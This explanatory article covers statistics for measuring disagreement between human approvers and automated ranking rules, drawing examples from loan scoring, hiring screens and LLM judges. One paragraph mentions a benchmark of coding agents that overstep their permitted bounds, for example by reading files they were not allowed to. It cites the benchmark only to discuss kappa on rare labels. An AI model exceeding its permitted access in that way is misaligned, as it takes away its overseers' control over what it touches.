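# Disagreement between human approvers and automated rankings: how to measure it and when to reassess the ranking rule

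## What is compared when people approve and a rule ranks

Many organisations split a decision between an automated procedure and a person. At a bank, software scores loan applicants and a credit officer signs off on them. Personnel departments do much the same with job candidates, and child-protection offices with the reports they receive. Bank examiners treat the rate of disagreement between person and procedure as something to monitor, and researchers who use one AI system to grade another compute similar figures. Working out what the disagreement means for the procedure is harder, and requires care about exactly what is being compared.

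The steps are nearly the same everywhere. The procedure scores each case and sorts the cases by score. It recommends approving cases at or above a cut-off, which is either a score or a place in the order, and rejecting those below it. A person, the approver, then looks at each case and confirms or overrules the recommendation.

Organisations keep the approver largely as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) covers ten policy documents on controversial risk assessment algorithms in the United States, all of which stress human discretion. In one of them, Northpointe, which developed the criminal-justice risk score COMPAS, conceded that its algorithm can make mistakes and encouraged staff to override it where appropriate. On this view, some disagreement between the approver and the ranking is a sign that the safeguard works.

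### Credit, hiring and AI judges

In consumer credit, the score usually comes from a scorecard. *Scoring and Modeling*, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wrote for its bank examiners, describes how one works. Each answer on the application and each entry in the credit file (time at the present address, earlier late payments, current debt) earns points from a table, and the points add up to the score. The bank then picks a cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. Most scores do little more than rank people by risk. To find the chance of default at a score of 680, the bank has to check how often people with that score actually default.

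Most large retail lenders let the system approve high scores and reject low ones outright, and send only borderline cases to an underwriter, according to *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The rate at which underwriters overrule the system therefore describes only applicants with scores near the cut-off. It is probably higher than the rate for the whole pool, since these are the closest calls.

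Hiring queues can hide even more disagreement. Chief Talent Officer's *Set the AI influence ceiling before your tools set it for you* (2026) gives an example in which a screening tool ranks 600 applicants, marks 450 as weak matches and removes them before the hiring manager looks. The manager reviews the other 150, interviews eight and makes an offer. She can turn down anyone among the 150 but cannot rescue any of the 450, because she never sees them. Her records will therefore show no rescued candidates, even if she would have disagreed with the tool about some of them. The same article describes how a firm can gradually reach this point without anyone approving the whole change. The tool first summarises résumés and later ranks them. Then somebody sets a cut-off because there are too many applications to handle, and eventually the cut-off starts to trigger rejection emails.

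Running human review alongside the tool can reveal candidates whom people would choose but the tool leaves out. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* reports that the consultancy West Monroe did this for six months before it adopted an AI sourcing bot from the recruiting platform Gem. The bot left out candidates whom the human reviewers preferred, and the firm worked with Gem to adjust the algorithm to West Monroe's standards. This is one company's account and gives no figures. It shows that the two selections differed, but not whether the omitted candidates would have done better in the job.

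The newest of these settings is the LLM judge, a large language model that scores or ranks the outputs of AI systems in place of a human rater. People then check a sample of its verdicts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people each labelled 30 responses for whether they broke a given rubric item. Their labels matched the judge's in 86.7% of 180 comparisons and one another's in 88.9% of 90 comparisons, so they agreed with the judge almost as often as with each other. Unlike decisions in a loan office, the human labels in such a study test the judge as a whole and do not overrule individual verdicts, but agreement is calculated the same way.

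### The ranking rule and the model inside it

The ranking rule is the whole procedure that orders cases and recommends an action, including its score, weights, filters and cut-off. The model is the learned function that supplies a score to that procedure. Some ranking rules have no model, such as a points table that a manager drew up from experience.

US bank regulators make a similar distinction. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the FDIC and the OCC, reserves the word "model" for complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes that have no such theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI as too new and fast-moving, so an LLM judge falls outside its scope. The guidance warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs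 can carry high risk if people misapply it.

In practice, an automated credit decision can depend on more than a single score. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, notes that automated systems may add "rules or overlays" to the credit decision, such as a rule that counts a bankruptcy on file separately from the score. A system may also use more than one model. The OCC describes an application system with seven: one for people with thin credit files, three for people with past delinquencies and three for people with longer, clean histories. An approver who keeps disagreeing with such a system may be disagreeing with only one of its models.

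The distinction matters because the parts need different repairs. If approvers keep turning down applicants with a recent bankruptcy, which the score ignores, the bank can add a filter without changing the model. If they agree with the order but keep approving applicants just below the cut-off, the cut-off is the likely problem. But if they would rank self-employed applicants in a different order, moving the cut-off won't resolve the disagreement, and the model may be weighing its inputs wrongly. Fixing that may require retraining, which means relearning the model from new data, whereas recalibration only adjusts what the scores mean.

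LLM judges also combine a score with a cut-off, though the cut-off is easier to overlook. For *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), researchers had a language model score 100 generated texts on grammar, meaning and overall quality, and counted a text as valid when its scores were above 9. The resulting yes-or-no labels matched human labels 80.9% of the time. The researchers chose the threshold of 9, and a threshold of 8 could have produced different labels from the same scores, and therefore a different rate of agreement with people.

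### Overrides, and a month of 1,000 cases

An override is an approver's decision that departs from the rule's recommendation. Lenders call it a high-side override when the approver rejects a case the rule recommends approving, and a low-side override when the approver approves a case the rule recommends rejecting. The names refer to which side of the cut-off the case is on. They can confuse people outside credit, where a high score often means high risk and therefore less favourable treatment, so it is safer to classify overrides by the recommendation than by the score.

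The FDIC also classifies overrides by the reason for them. Informational overrides are based on a fact that the scoring process did not include, policy overrides follow special rules that management has set for certain types of application, and intuitional overrides rest on judgment alone. An approver who makes a policy override may agree with the score and only be following another of management's instructions. If the bank added that instruction to the rule as a filter, the override would no longer be counted, even though nobody had changed their mind. The number of overrides therefore depends partly on which instructions an organisation includes in its rule.

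The running example is an invented lender that receives 1,000 applications in one month. Its approvers review every application. The rule recommends 200 for approval, of which the approvers approve 150 and reject 50. They also approve 40 of the 800 that the rule would reject.

| | Approver approves | Approver rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule recommends approval | 150 | 50 (high-side overrides) | 200 |
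| Rule recommends rejection | 40 (low-side overrides) | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

The FDIC defines three rates, each with its own denominator. The override rate is all overrides divided by all applicants, which gives 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. The high-side rate is the number of rejected applicants above the cut-off divided by everyone above it, which gives 50 out of 200, or 25%. The low-side rate is the number of approved applicants below the cut-off divided by everyone below it, which gives 40 out of 800, or 5%. A manager who hears only the 9% figure may not realise that the approvers rejected a quarter of the applicants the rule would have approved.

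Totals are an even worse guide to disagreement. The rule would have approved 200 applicants, and the approvers approved 190. These totals are close because overrides in the two directions mostly cancelled out, so anyone who watched only the monthly approval volume would see almost no disagreement.

The four counts also don't show where in the order the 90 cases fall. In an example tracking table from the OCC, approvals drop sharply below a score of 650, which looks like the cut-off. Lenders in that table deny 50 of the 450 applicants who score 650 to 674 and approve 60 of the 410 who score 625 to 649. Overrides are rarer far from the cut-off, with 5 denials among the 105 applicants who score 750 to 799 and 2 approvals among the 52 who score below 600. Overrides that cluster near the cut-off suggest disagreement about close calls. If the running example's 50 high-side overrides came from the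 top of the list, the lender would have more reason to worry about the order itself.

### Agreement and being right

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity, though people often call both "accuracy". Reliability means that raters who judge the same cases reach the same answers. Validity means that the answers are right, judged by the purpose of the decision. For example, approving a loan was right if the borrower repays, and leaving a patient on the waiting list was right if the patient did not need urgent care. Two credit officers who share a prejudice against a neighbourhood can agree closely about its residents while both misjudging them.

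In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three LLM judges scored machine-written analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the LLM judges agreed with one another far more than the people did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Yet each LLM judge's scores correlated only weakly, at 0.16 to 0.33, with the average of the human scores. The paper concludes that the LLM judges' agreement reflects a pattern the models share rather than human judgment. That seems fair, but the three people hardly agreed with one another, so even an excellent judge could not closely match their average. The result is a good reason not to replace these people with these LLM judges, but it doesn't show who read the cases better.

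The running example has the same gap between the approvers and the rule. If every application has a right answer, then one side is wrong in each of the 90 overrides, but the table doesn't show which. In the other 910 cases, both may be wrong. Some of that agreement may also be deference, because the approver has usually seen the score before deciding. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that found opposite tendencies. In some, people discounted an algorithm after they had watched it err, even when it still did better than the human alternative. In others, laypeople gave algorithmic advice more weight than the same kind of advice from a person.

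Evidence on whether people or rules tend to be right is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline workers who screen reports of child maltreatment using a risk score. The workers followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that people can notice a faulty score, which is a different skill from improving on a sound one. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adds that such workers have helped to narrow racial disparities, but it also cites judges in Kentucky who overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A lender that simply trained its rule to imitate its approvers could copy this kind of bias along with their knowledge.

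Sometimes a person and an automated system disagree because they apply different standards, and neither has made a mistake. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared LLM judges with a human annotator on 102 claims. One of the judges, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the annotator considered supported, which the paper attributes to a stricter reading of what counts as overstated in borderline cases. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* similarly says that frequent overrides in credit decisions suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies or objectives, either of which could be at fault.

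Regulators make two points about overrides that are in tension but can both be true of the same bank at the same time. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off, while the OCC says that overrides may reveal important information missing from the model.

The lender with 90 overrides should first measure how much its approvers and the ranking disagree, correcting for agreement expected by chance, usually with kappa. It should then compare the result with the disagreement among the approvers themselves, since 90 overrides would need little explanation if two credit officers reviewing the same files differed on 100. If the approvers disagree with the ranking more than with each other, the lender should check whether the gap lasts or reflects an unusual month. A lasting gap is worth tracing to a cause, such as missing information, a conflicting policy or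 a few idiosyncratic approvers. The lender should then assess who was right, which is difficult because it will learn whether the 40 low-side borrowers repay but not whether the 50 rejected applicants would have repaid. It should decide what to change, if anything, only after these steps.

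## Measuring agreement on yes-or-no decisions

The lender's table yields several percentages besides the 9% override rate. The 50 high-side overrides are 5% of all applications, 25% of the rule's recommended approvals, 56% of all overrides and 6% of the approvers' rejections. Two managers could correctly report "5%" and "25%" for the same month, so an override rate means little without its denominator. The high-side and low-side counts, 50 and 40, are close only because the rule recommends four times as many rejections as approvals.

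People often quote limits on overrides without giving the denominator. On the trade site BankersOnline, a reader asked about a guideline under which examiners look for discrimination once a lender overrides scores "by more than 10%". The site replied that OCC examiners reportedly used the figure, although their written procedures did not include it. The guideline can't be applied as the reader worded it, because it doesn't say what the 10% is a percentage of. The lender in the running example is within the limit if the 10% refers to all applications, but far over it if the 10% refers to recommended approvals.

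The denominator should also leave out cases that no approver saw. If approvers review 300 borderline files out of 1,000 and override 45, they have overridden 15% of the decisions they reviewed. Dividing by all 1,000 gives 4.5%, and that figure would fall further if the lender automated more of its decisions, even if the approvers' judgment stayed the same.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can also be high when an approver exercises no judgment. An approver who rejected every application without opening a file would still agree with the rule on 800 of the 1,000 cases. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this kind of agreement. The calculation has three steps.

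First, find the observed agreement. Both sides approve 150 cases and both reject 760, so they agree on 910 out of 1,000, or 0.91.

The second step is to calculate how often the rule and the approvers would agree if their decisions were unrelated. The rule approves 20% of applications and the approvers approve 19%, so both would approve 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.038 of the cases and both would reject 0.80 × 0.81 = 0.648. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.686.

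Third, divide the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.91 − 0.686) / (1 − 0.686) = 0.224 / 0.314 ≈ 0.71

Put another way, the lender had 90 disagreements, 71% fewer than the 314 that unrelated decisions would have produced. Kappa is 1 when the two sides always agree, 0 when they agree as often as unrelated decisions would, and negative when they agree less often than that. The approver who rejects everything gets a kappa of 0 because observed and chance agreement are both 0.80.

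### When one answer is rare

Suppose that in another month the rule recommends only 60 of 1,000 applicants, and the approvers again make 50 high-side and 40 low-side overrides.

| | Approver approves | Approver rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule recommends approval | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Rule recommends rejection | 40 | 900 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Observed agreement is still 0.91, but chance agreement is now 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.896, because two parties who each reject nearly everyone will agree most of the time even if they decide independently. Kappa is (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.13.

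Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and it is common in the evaluation of AI systems. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used two annotators to check a pipeline that gathers reports of AI harms from social media, kappa was 0.000 wherever one annotator gave every item the same label. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed in 13 of 14 cases. It also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which they agreed in all 14, but the formula cannot produce that value. With perfect agreement, kappa is 1, or undefined (zero divided by zero) if both raters gave the same answer in every case. The 0.00 is presumably a substitute for an undefined value.

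Many papers treat the low kappa values as an artifact of the calculation. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their permitted bounds, compared judgments by the language model Gemini-3-Flash with those of human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that rarely occurred. The paper attributes the negative values largely to this rarity, which it says "mechanically" deflates kappa.

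That explanation is only partly right, because the rarity of violations explains how raw agreement can be high while kappa is just below zero, but isn't evidence that the judge can find violations. Kappa falls below zero only when the two sides say yes to the same case less often than they would if their decisions were unrelated. When violations are very rare, unrelated decisions would hardly ever flag the same case, so a kappa just below zero probably means that the judge and the people never flagged the same violation. A judge that missed every violation would score about the same.

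The lean month is similar. Between them, the rule and the approvers chose 100 people to approve, but they agreed on only 10. That is a serious disagreement if the lender cares about choosing the right borrowers, and the 91% agreement rate obscures it. If the lender mainly wants to keep out hundreds of plainly unsuitable applicants, the 900 shared rejections matter more, and kappa overstates the disagreement.

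### AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa

Two alternatives keep kappa's formula but change the chance term. Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 0.5, as if both sides tossed fair coins. It therefore depends only on observed agreement, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) points out, and equals twice the observed agreement minus one. PABAK is 0.82 for both of the lender's months.

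The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumed that raters are sure about most cases and guess on the rest, where they agree half the time by chance. He estimated the share of guesses from how evenly the answers split. If p is the average of the two approval rates, the chance term is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. In the running example, p is 0.195, the chance term is 0.314, and AC1 is (0.91 − 0.314) / (1 − 0.314), or 0.87.

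| | Original month | Lean month |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| PABAK | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AC1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| AC1 if approvers had decided at random | 0.54 | 0.88 |

Supporters of AC1 like that it stays close to raw agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, studied clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. For one disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of patients, but kappa was as low as 0.565, where AC1 was 0.757. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends switching to a measure such as AC1 once either answer makes up more than about 60% of cases. AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa in simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues, cited in Menzner and Leidner's *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026).

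The main objection comes from Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that AC1's chance term is the rate at which two unrelated raters would *disagree*, given the same average approval rate. In the running example, the two chance terms, 0.686 and 0.314, add up to one. AC1 therefore rises as one answer becomes rarer, even though agreement is then more likely by chance. In their example, two raters each say yes 90% of the time and agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

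The last row of the table shows the same thing for the lender. If the approvers had chosen their 50 approvals at random in the lean month, AC1 would have been about 0.88, compared with 0.90 for their actual decisions. PABAK has the same problem, with 0.79 for random choices and 0.82 for the actual ones. When approvals are rare, neither statistic is much use for finding out whether approvers and the rule are choosing the same people.

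A lender that wants to know this should therefore keep kappa as its main statistic but report others with it. Positive agreement, the number of shared approvals divided by the average number each side approved, is easier to interpret. It was 150 / 195, or 77%, in the original month and 10 / 55, or 18%, in the lean one. The same calculation for rejections gives about 94% and 95%. Menzner and Leidner recommend naming the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with raw agreement, the frequency of each answer, and at least one alternative coefficient. Choosing in advance matters most, since otherwise the lender could pick 0.90 over 0.13 after seeing both.

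### Graded decisions and several approvers

Some decisions have more than two possible answers. When a lender sends applicants with borderline scores for further review, the rule can recommend approval, review, or rejection. An approver who rejects an applicant marked for review disagrees with the rule less than one who rejects an applicant marked for approval.

Weighted kappa allows for this by giving each disagreement a weight:

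weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights count a disagreement of one grade as 1 and of two grades as 2. Quadratic weights square the distance, giving 1 and 4. Suppose 100 files come out like this:

| Rule's recommendation | Approver rejects | Approver refers | Approver approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Refer | 8 | 10 | 2 |
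| Approve | 2 | 2 | 16 |

Twenty files differ by one grade and four by two. With linear weights, the observed disagreement is 20 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 28. If the decisions were unrelated but had the same totals, we would expect 32 one-grade and 24 two-grade differences, for a weighted disagreement of 80. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 28/80 = 0.65. Quadratic weights give 0.72, while ordinary kappa, which counts all disagreements equally, gives 0.57. Because the choice of weights changes the result, the lender should choose them before seeing the results, ideally based on how much each kind of disagreement costs.

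Weighting kappa does not solve the problem of rare answers. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, found that linearly and quadratically weighted kappas also become unstable when annotators give nearly everything the same grade.

The choice of statistic can change which comparison looks better. *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated audit that gave 75 instruction packages for medical AI agents one of four release grades. Linearly weighted kappa on the grades was 0.270 between two experts and 0.215 between the system and the experts' consensus, so by this measure the system did slightly worse than a second expert. The packages also had scores from 0 to 100. On these, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between items, was 0.300 between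 the experts and 0.449 between the system and the consensus. The abstract highlights this second comparison. However, the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap widely, and a consensus of two people is less variable than one person's judgment, so neither statistic establishes whether the system does better or worse than a second expert.

Kappa compares two parties. When several approvers each read some of the files, Krippendorff's alpha can handle the gaps:

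alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

For yes-or-no decisions, observed disagreement is the share of rating pairs within each file that disagree, averaged across files and weighted by each file's number of ratings. Expected disagreement is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from all the files differ. Suppose three approvers share five files. All three approve the first and all three reject the second. Two read the third and both reject it, and two read the fourth and disagree. Only one reads the fifth, which is excluded because it has no second rating to compare. That leaves four approvals and six rejections. Observed disagreement is 2/10, since the only disputed file has two of the ten ratings. Expected disagreement is 2 × 4 × 6 / (10 × 9) = 0.533. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.533, or about 0.63.

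Alpha and Cohen's kappa are not quite equivalent, even for two raters and complete data, although James (2026) equates them in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics. Alpha pools the raters' approval rates, whereas kappa keeps them separate. In the running example both come to 0.71 because the approval rates are nearly the same. If the approvers accepted only 50 of the rule's 200 recommendations and approved nobody else, kappa would be 0.35 and alpha 0.31. Alpha suits disagreement among approvers, who are meant to be interchangeable, but kappa is a better fit for comparing them with the rule.

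### Which way the overrides lean

McNemar's test shows whether overrides go in one direction more often than chance would explain. It ignores the 910 agreements and uses only the 90 overrides. If approvers had no tendency to be stricter or more lenient than the rule, each override would be equally likely to go either way, and about 45 would fall on each side. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

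(50 − 40)² / (50 + 40) = 100/90 ≈ 1.11

A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time, so the lender has no good evidence of a lean in either direction. The split would have to reach about 55 to 35 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

This result can occur even when the override rates are very different, as they are here (25% and 5%). McNemar's test in effect compares the two approval totals, 190 and 200, so it does not detect disagreements that cancel out. Disagreements can also split evenly overall but lean in opposite directions in different groups. The San Francisco Fed warns that inconsistent use of overrides in either direction may amount to illegal discrimination, so a lender should also compare both override rates across groups of similar applicants.

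### One approver's decisions are not independent

The 25% high-side rate comes from 200 decisions. If these were independent, the usual formula would give a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), about 3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 31%. But a strict approver tends to be strict on file after file, so decisions by the same person tend to be correlated. Suppose that five approvers each handled 40 of the 200 files and rejected 4, 6, 8, 10 and 22 of them. Their rates range from 10% to 55%, and one person made nearly half the overrides.

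When all approvers have handled the same number of files, a simple remedy is to treat each approver's rate as a single observation. The five rates average 25%, with a standard deviation of 17.7 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 7.9 points. With only five observations, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from about 3% to 47%. The 200 decisions give about as much precision as 30 independent ones. Where caseloads differ, the lender can use standard errors clustered by approver, or repeatedly resample approvers, keeping each one's decisions together, but neither method works well with as few as five people.

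The wide interval applies if the lender wants to know what to expect from approvers in general, including future ones. For these five people on similar files, the uncertainty is much smaller and the interval of 19% to 31% is about right. In either case, it makes sense to look at the approver with 22 rejections before the rule. The same dependence undermines McNemar's test and any interval for kappa. Standard software can add further errors. Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, is not valid for confidence intervals, though packages including SPSS have used it.

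### Verbal scales

Reports often translate kappa into words, using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes.

Applying the verbal labels to AC1 makes the problem worse. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should do it, but people still do. In *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that locate events in video, a second annotator repeated the quality checks, and most of the checks gave a result of "acceptable". For surgical videos, the two annotators agreed on 83% of decisions, with an AC1 of 0.782, which would be labelled "substantial". If each decision was either acceptable or not, those figures imply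 a kappa of about 0.2, on the border between "slight" and "fair".

Labels such as "substantial" and "moderate" are also unsuitable as triggers for reassessing a rule, even when the statistic really is kappa. If a recession reduces the rule's recommended approvals from 200 to 40 out of 1,000 applicants, and approvers still overturn 25% of recommended approvals and 5% of recommended rejections, they will make 10 high-side and 48 low-side overrides. The overall override rate drops from 9% to 5.8%, which looks like an improvement, but kappa falls from 0.71 to 0.48, or from "substantial" to "moderate". A trigger that required "substantial" agreement would force a review because of the recession, even though approvers are just as likely as before to overturn each kind of recommendation.

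The two directional rates are a better basis, with control limits to show how much each normally varies from month to month. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) proposes a ceiling based on the model's "natural error rate", the rate at which it would misclassify borrowers given its power to separate good from bad. If a model is wrong about 4% of applicants and approvers override 9%, they must be overturning some correct recommendations. However, approvers can stay below the ceiling and still override the wrong cases.

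### Which statistic to use

| Question | Statistic | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the rule's output do approvers change? | Override rate, all reviewed cases | 9% |
| How often do they overturn each kind of recommendation? | High-side and low-side rates | 25% and 5% |
| Do they choose the same people more often than chance would? | Cohen's kappa, with positive agreement | 0.71 and 77% |
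| How far apart are they on a graded decision? | Weighted kappa | Needs more than two grades |
| Do several approvers agree with one another? | Krippendorff's alpha | Needs files with at least two approvers |
| Are approvers stricter or more lenient overall? | McNemar's test | No clear lean (50 against 40) |

The high-side and low-side rates are the most useful of these for routine monitoring, because they are easy to explain and don't shift merely because the rule recommends fewer people. All of these statistics use only the final decisions, so they would be the same even if the approvers would have ranked the 150 applicants approved by both them and the rule in a completely different order from the rule. Detecting that difference takes a measure such as rank correlation.

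## Measuring agreement on order

Override counts treat a rejection at the top of the list the same as one just above the cut-off. To measure disagreement about order, the lender must also use each case's rank.

### Approvals as labels on a ranked list

Approvers rarely write down a ranking, but the lender can check how close to the top of the rule's list their approved cases fall. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen approved case ranks above a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. This is called the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of approved cases above a cut-off against the share of rejected cases above it, as the cut-off moves down the list. An AUC of 1 means that every approved case ranks above every rejected one, while random approvals would average 0.5.

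Suppose approvers review ten ranked cases and approve those at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7. Pairing each of the four approved cases with each of the six rejected cases gives 24 pairs. The cases at ranks 1 and 2 each outrank all six rejected cases, the one at rank 4 outranks five, and the one at rank 7 outranks three. The ranking therefore puts 20 of the 24 pairs in the right order, for an AUC of 0.83. With a cut-off after rank 4, the same decisions include two overrides, a rejection at rank 3 and an approval at rank 7.

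Other choices would also produce two overrides and the same kappa, but a very different AUC:

| Ranks the approvers approve | Overrides | Kappa | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 4, 10 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Approvers who choose the cases ranked 1, 2, 3 and 5 differ from the rule only on two neighbouring cases, those ranked 4 and 5, whereas approvers who choose 2, 3, 4 and 10 have rejected the top-ranked case and approved the bottom-ranked one.

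The lender with 90 overrides can't calculate its AUC from the monthly table. Its 190 approvals and 810 rejections make 153,900 pairs of one approved and one rejected applicant. In 114,000 of these, the approved applicant is above the cut-off and the rejected one is below it, so the order is certainly right. In 2,000, the positions are reversed, so the order is wrong. The order of the remaining pairs depends on the individual scores, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.99.

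Credit modellers usually calculate AUC against repayment, so a report should make clear when it uses approvals instead. An AUC based on approvals measures agreement with the approvers, and it will be too high if the approvers saw the scores and deferred to them. It will usually be lower if they reviewed only borderline files, because the pairs that are easy to order are missing.

Pooling decisions from several approvers can also understate agreement. A strict officer may reject a strong applicant while a lenient colleague approves a weaker one. That pair counts against the rule even if both officers would rank the two applicants as the rule does. Calculating AUC separately for each officer's files and averaging the results avoids this.

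### Comparing two full rankings

AUC ignores the order within the approved group. To check that order, the lender could ask an officer to sort a small sample of approved files from safest to riskiest without seeing the scores, then compare the officer's order with the rule's ranking.

Kendall's tau does this pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same case first and discordant if they don't. As *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* defines it, for n items:

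tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the rule might rank five applicants A, B, C, D, E while the officer ranks them B, A, C, D, E. Nine of the ten pairs are concordant and one (A and B) is discordant, so tau is 0.8. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the opposite order is (1 − tau) / 2, here 10%.

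Spearman's correlation uses the number of places, d, by which each case moves:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A and B each move one place, so the sum is 2 and rho is 0.9. The same two rankings therefore give 0.8 on one measure and 0.9 on the other, which matters when comparing reports.

Spearman's formula squares the distances, so it penalises a single large move more heavily than tau does. If the officer's order were B, C, D, E, A, four pairs would be discordant, giving a tau of 0.2 and a rho of 0. The order C, B, A, E, D also has four discordant pairs, but its rho is 0.5 because no case moves more than two places. When Spearman's correlation is unusually low compared with tau, the lender should look for a few files that moved a long way and read them.

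Scorecards often give several applicants the same score. A version called tau-b allows for these ties:

tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(untied pairs in one ranking × untied pairs in the other)

Tau-b is less suitable when one side gives only yes-or-no answers. In the ten-case example, tau-b is (20 − 4) / √(45 × 24), or 0.49. Even if the approvers had chosen exactly the top four, tau-b would have been only 0.73, while AUC would have been 1.

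### Giving the top of the list more weight

If the officer had swapped D and E instead of A and B, tau would still be 0.8 and Spearman's correlation would still be 0.9. But if there is money for only one loan, only the swap of A and B changes who gets it.

The simplest remedy is to count how many cases the two rankings share in their first k places and divide by k. When k is 1, the overlap is 0 after A and B swap and 1 after D and E swap. When k is 2, the overlap is 1 after either swap, because the measure ignores order within the first k places. It works best when k is the number of places available. In the example of ten cases, the rule's top four and the approvers' four share three cases, an overlap of 75%.

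Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids choosing a single k. It averages the overlap at every depth, with less weight on each further step down the list:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is the overlap in the top position, A₂ the overlap in the top two, and so on. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. It corresponds to the chance that someone reading down the list goes on to the next case. On average, a reader looks at ten cases when p = 0.9 and two when p = 0.5.

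Swapping A and B changes only A₁, which falls from 1 to 0. Swapping D and E changes only A₄, which falls from 1 to 0.75. (Both lists contain the same five cases, so overlap counts as 1 from the fifth place on.)

Another option, tau-AP, adapts Kendall's tau by treating one ranking as the reference. For each case after the first in the other ranking, it calculates the share of higher-ranked cases that the reference also ranks above that case. It then averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1.

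| Measure | A and B swapped | D and E swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Overlap in the first place | 0 | 1 |
| RBO with p = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| RBO with p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Tau-AP | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The choice of p makes a large difference when the disagreement is at the top of the list, so the lender should set p in advance, based on how far down the list it makes decisions.

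### Pairwise accuracy

People find it easier to choose between two items than to rank a long list. AI developers therefore collect these choices and use them to train reward models, which score a system's outputs by how likely people are to prefer them. Developers then test a reward model on pairs left out of its training. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the output the person preferred gets the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. Researchers test LLM judges in the same way.

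For two complete rankings without ties, pairwise accuracy over all pairs equals (tau + 1) / 2, so a tau of 0.8 corresponds to 90% accuracy. AUC is pairwise accuracy on only the pairs that contain one approved and one rejected case.

A judge's score depends heavily on which pairs the researchers choose. A judge that is right on 98% of obvious pairs and 60% of close ones scores 79% on an even mix, but about 90% if four-fifths of the pairs are obvious. Reporting accuracy separately for obvious and close pairs prevents a large share of obvious pairs from hiding poor accuracy on close ones.

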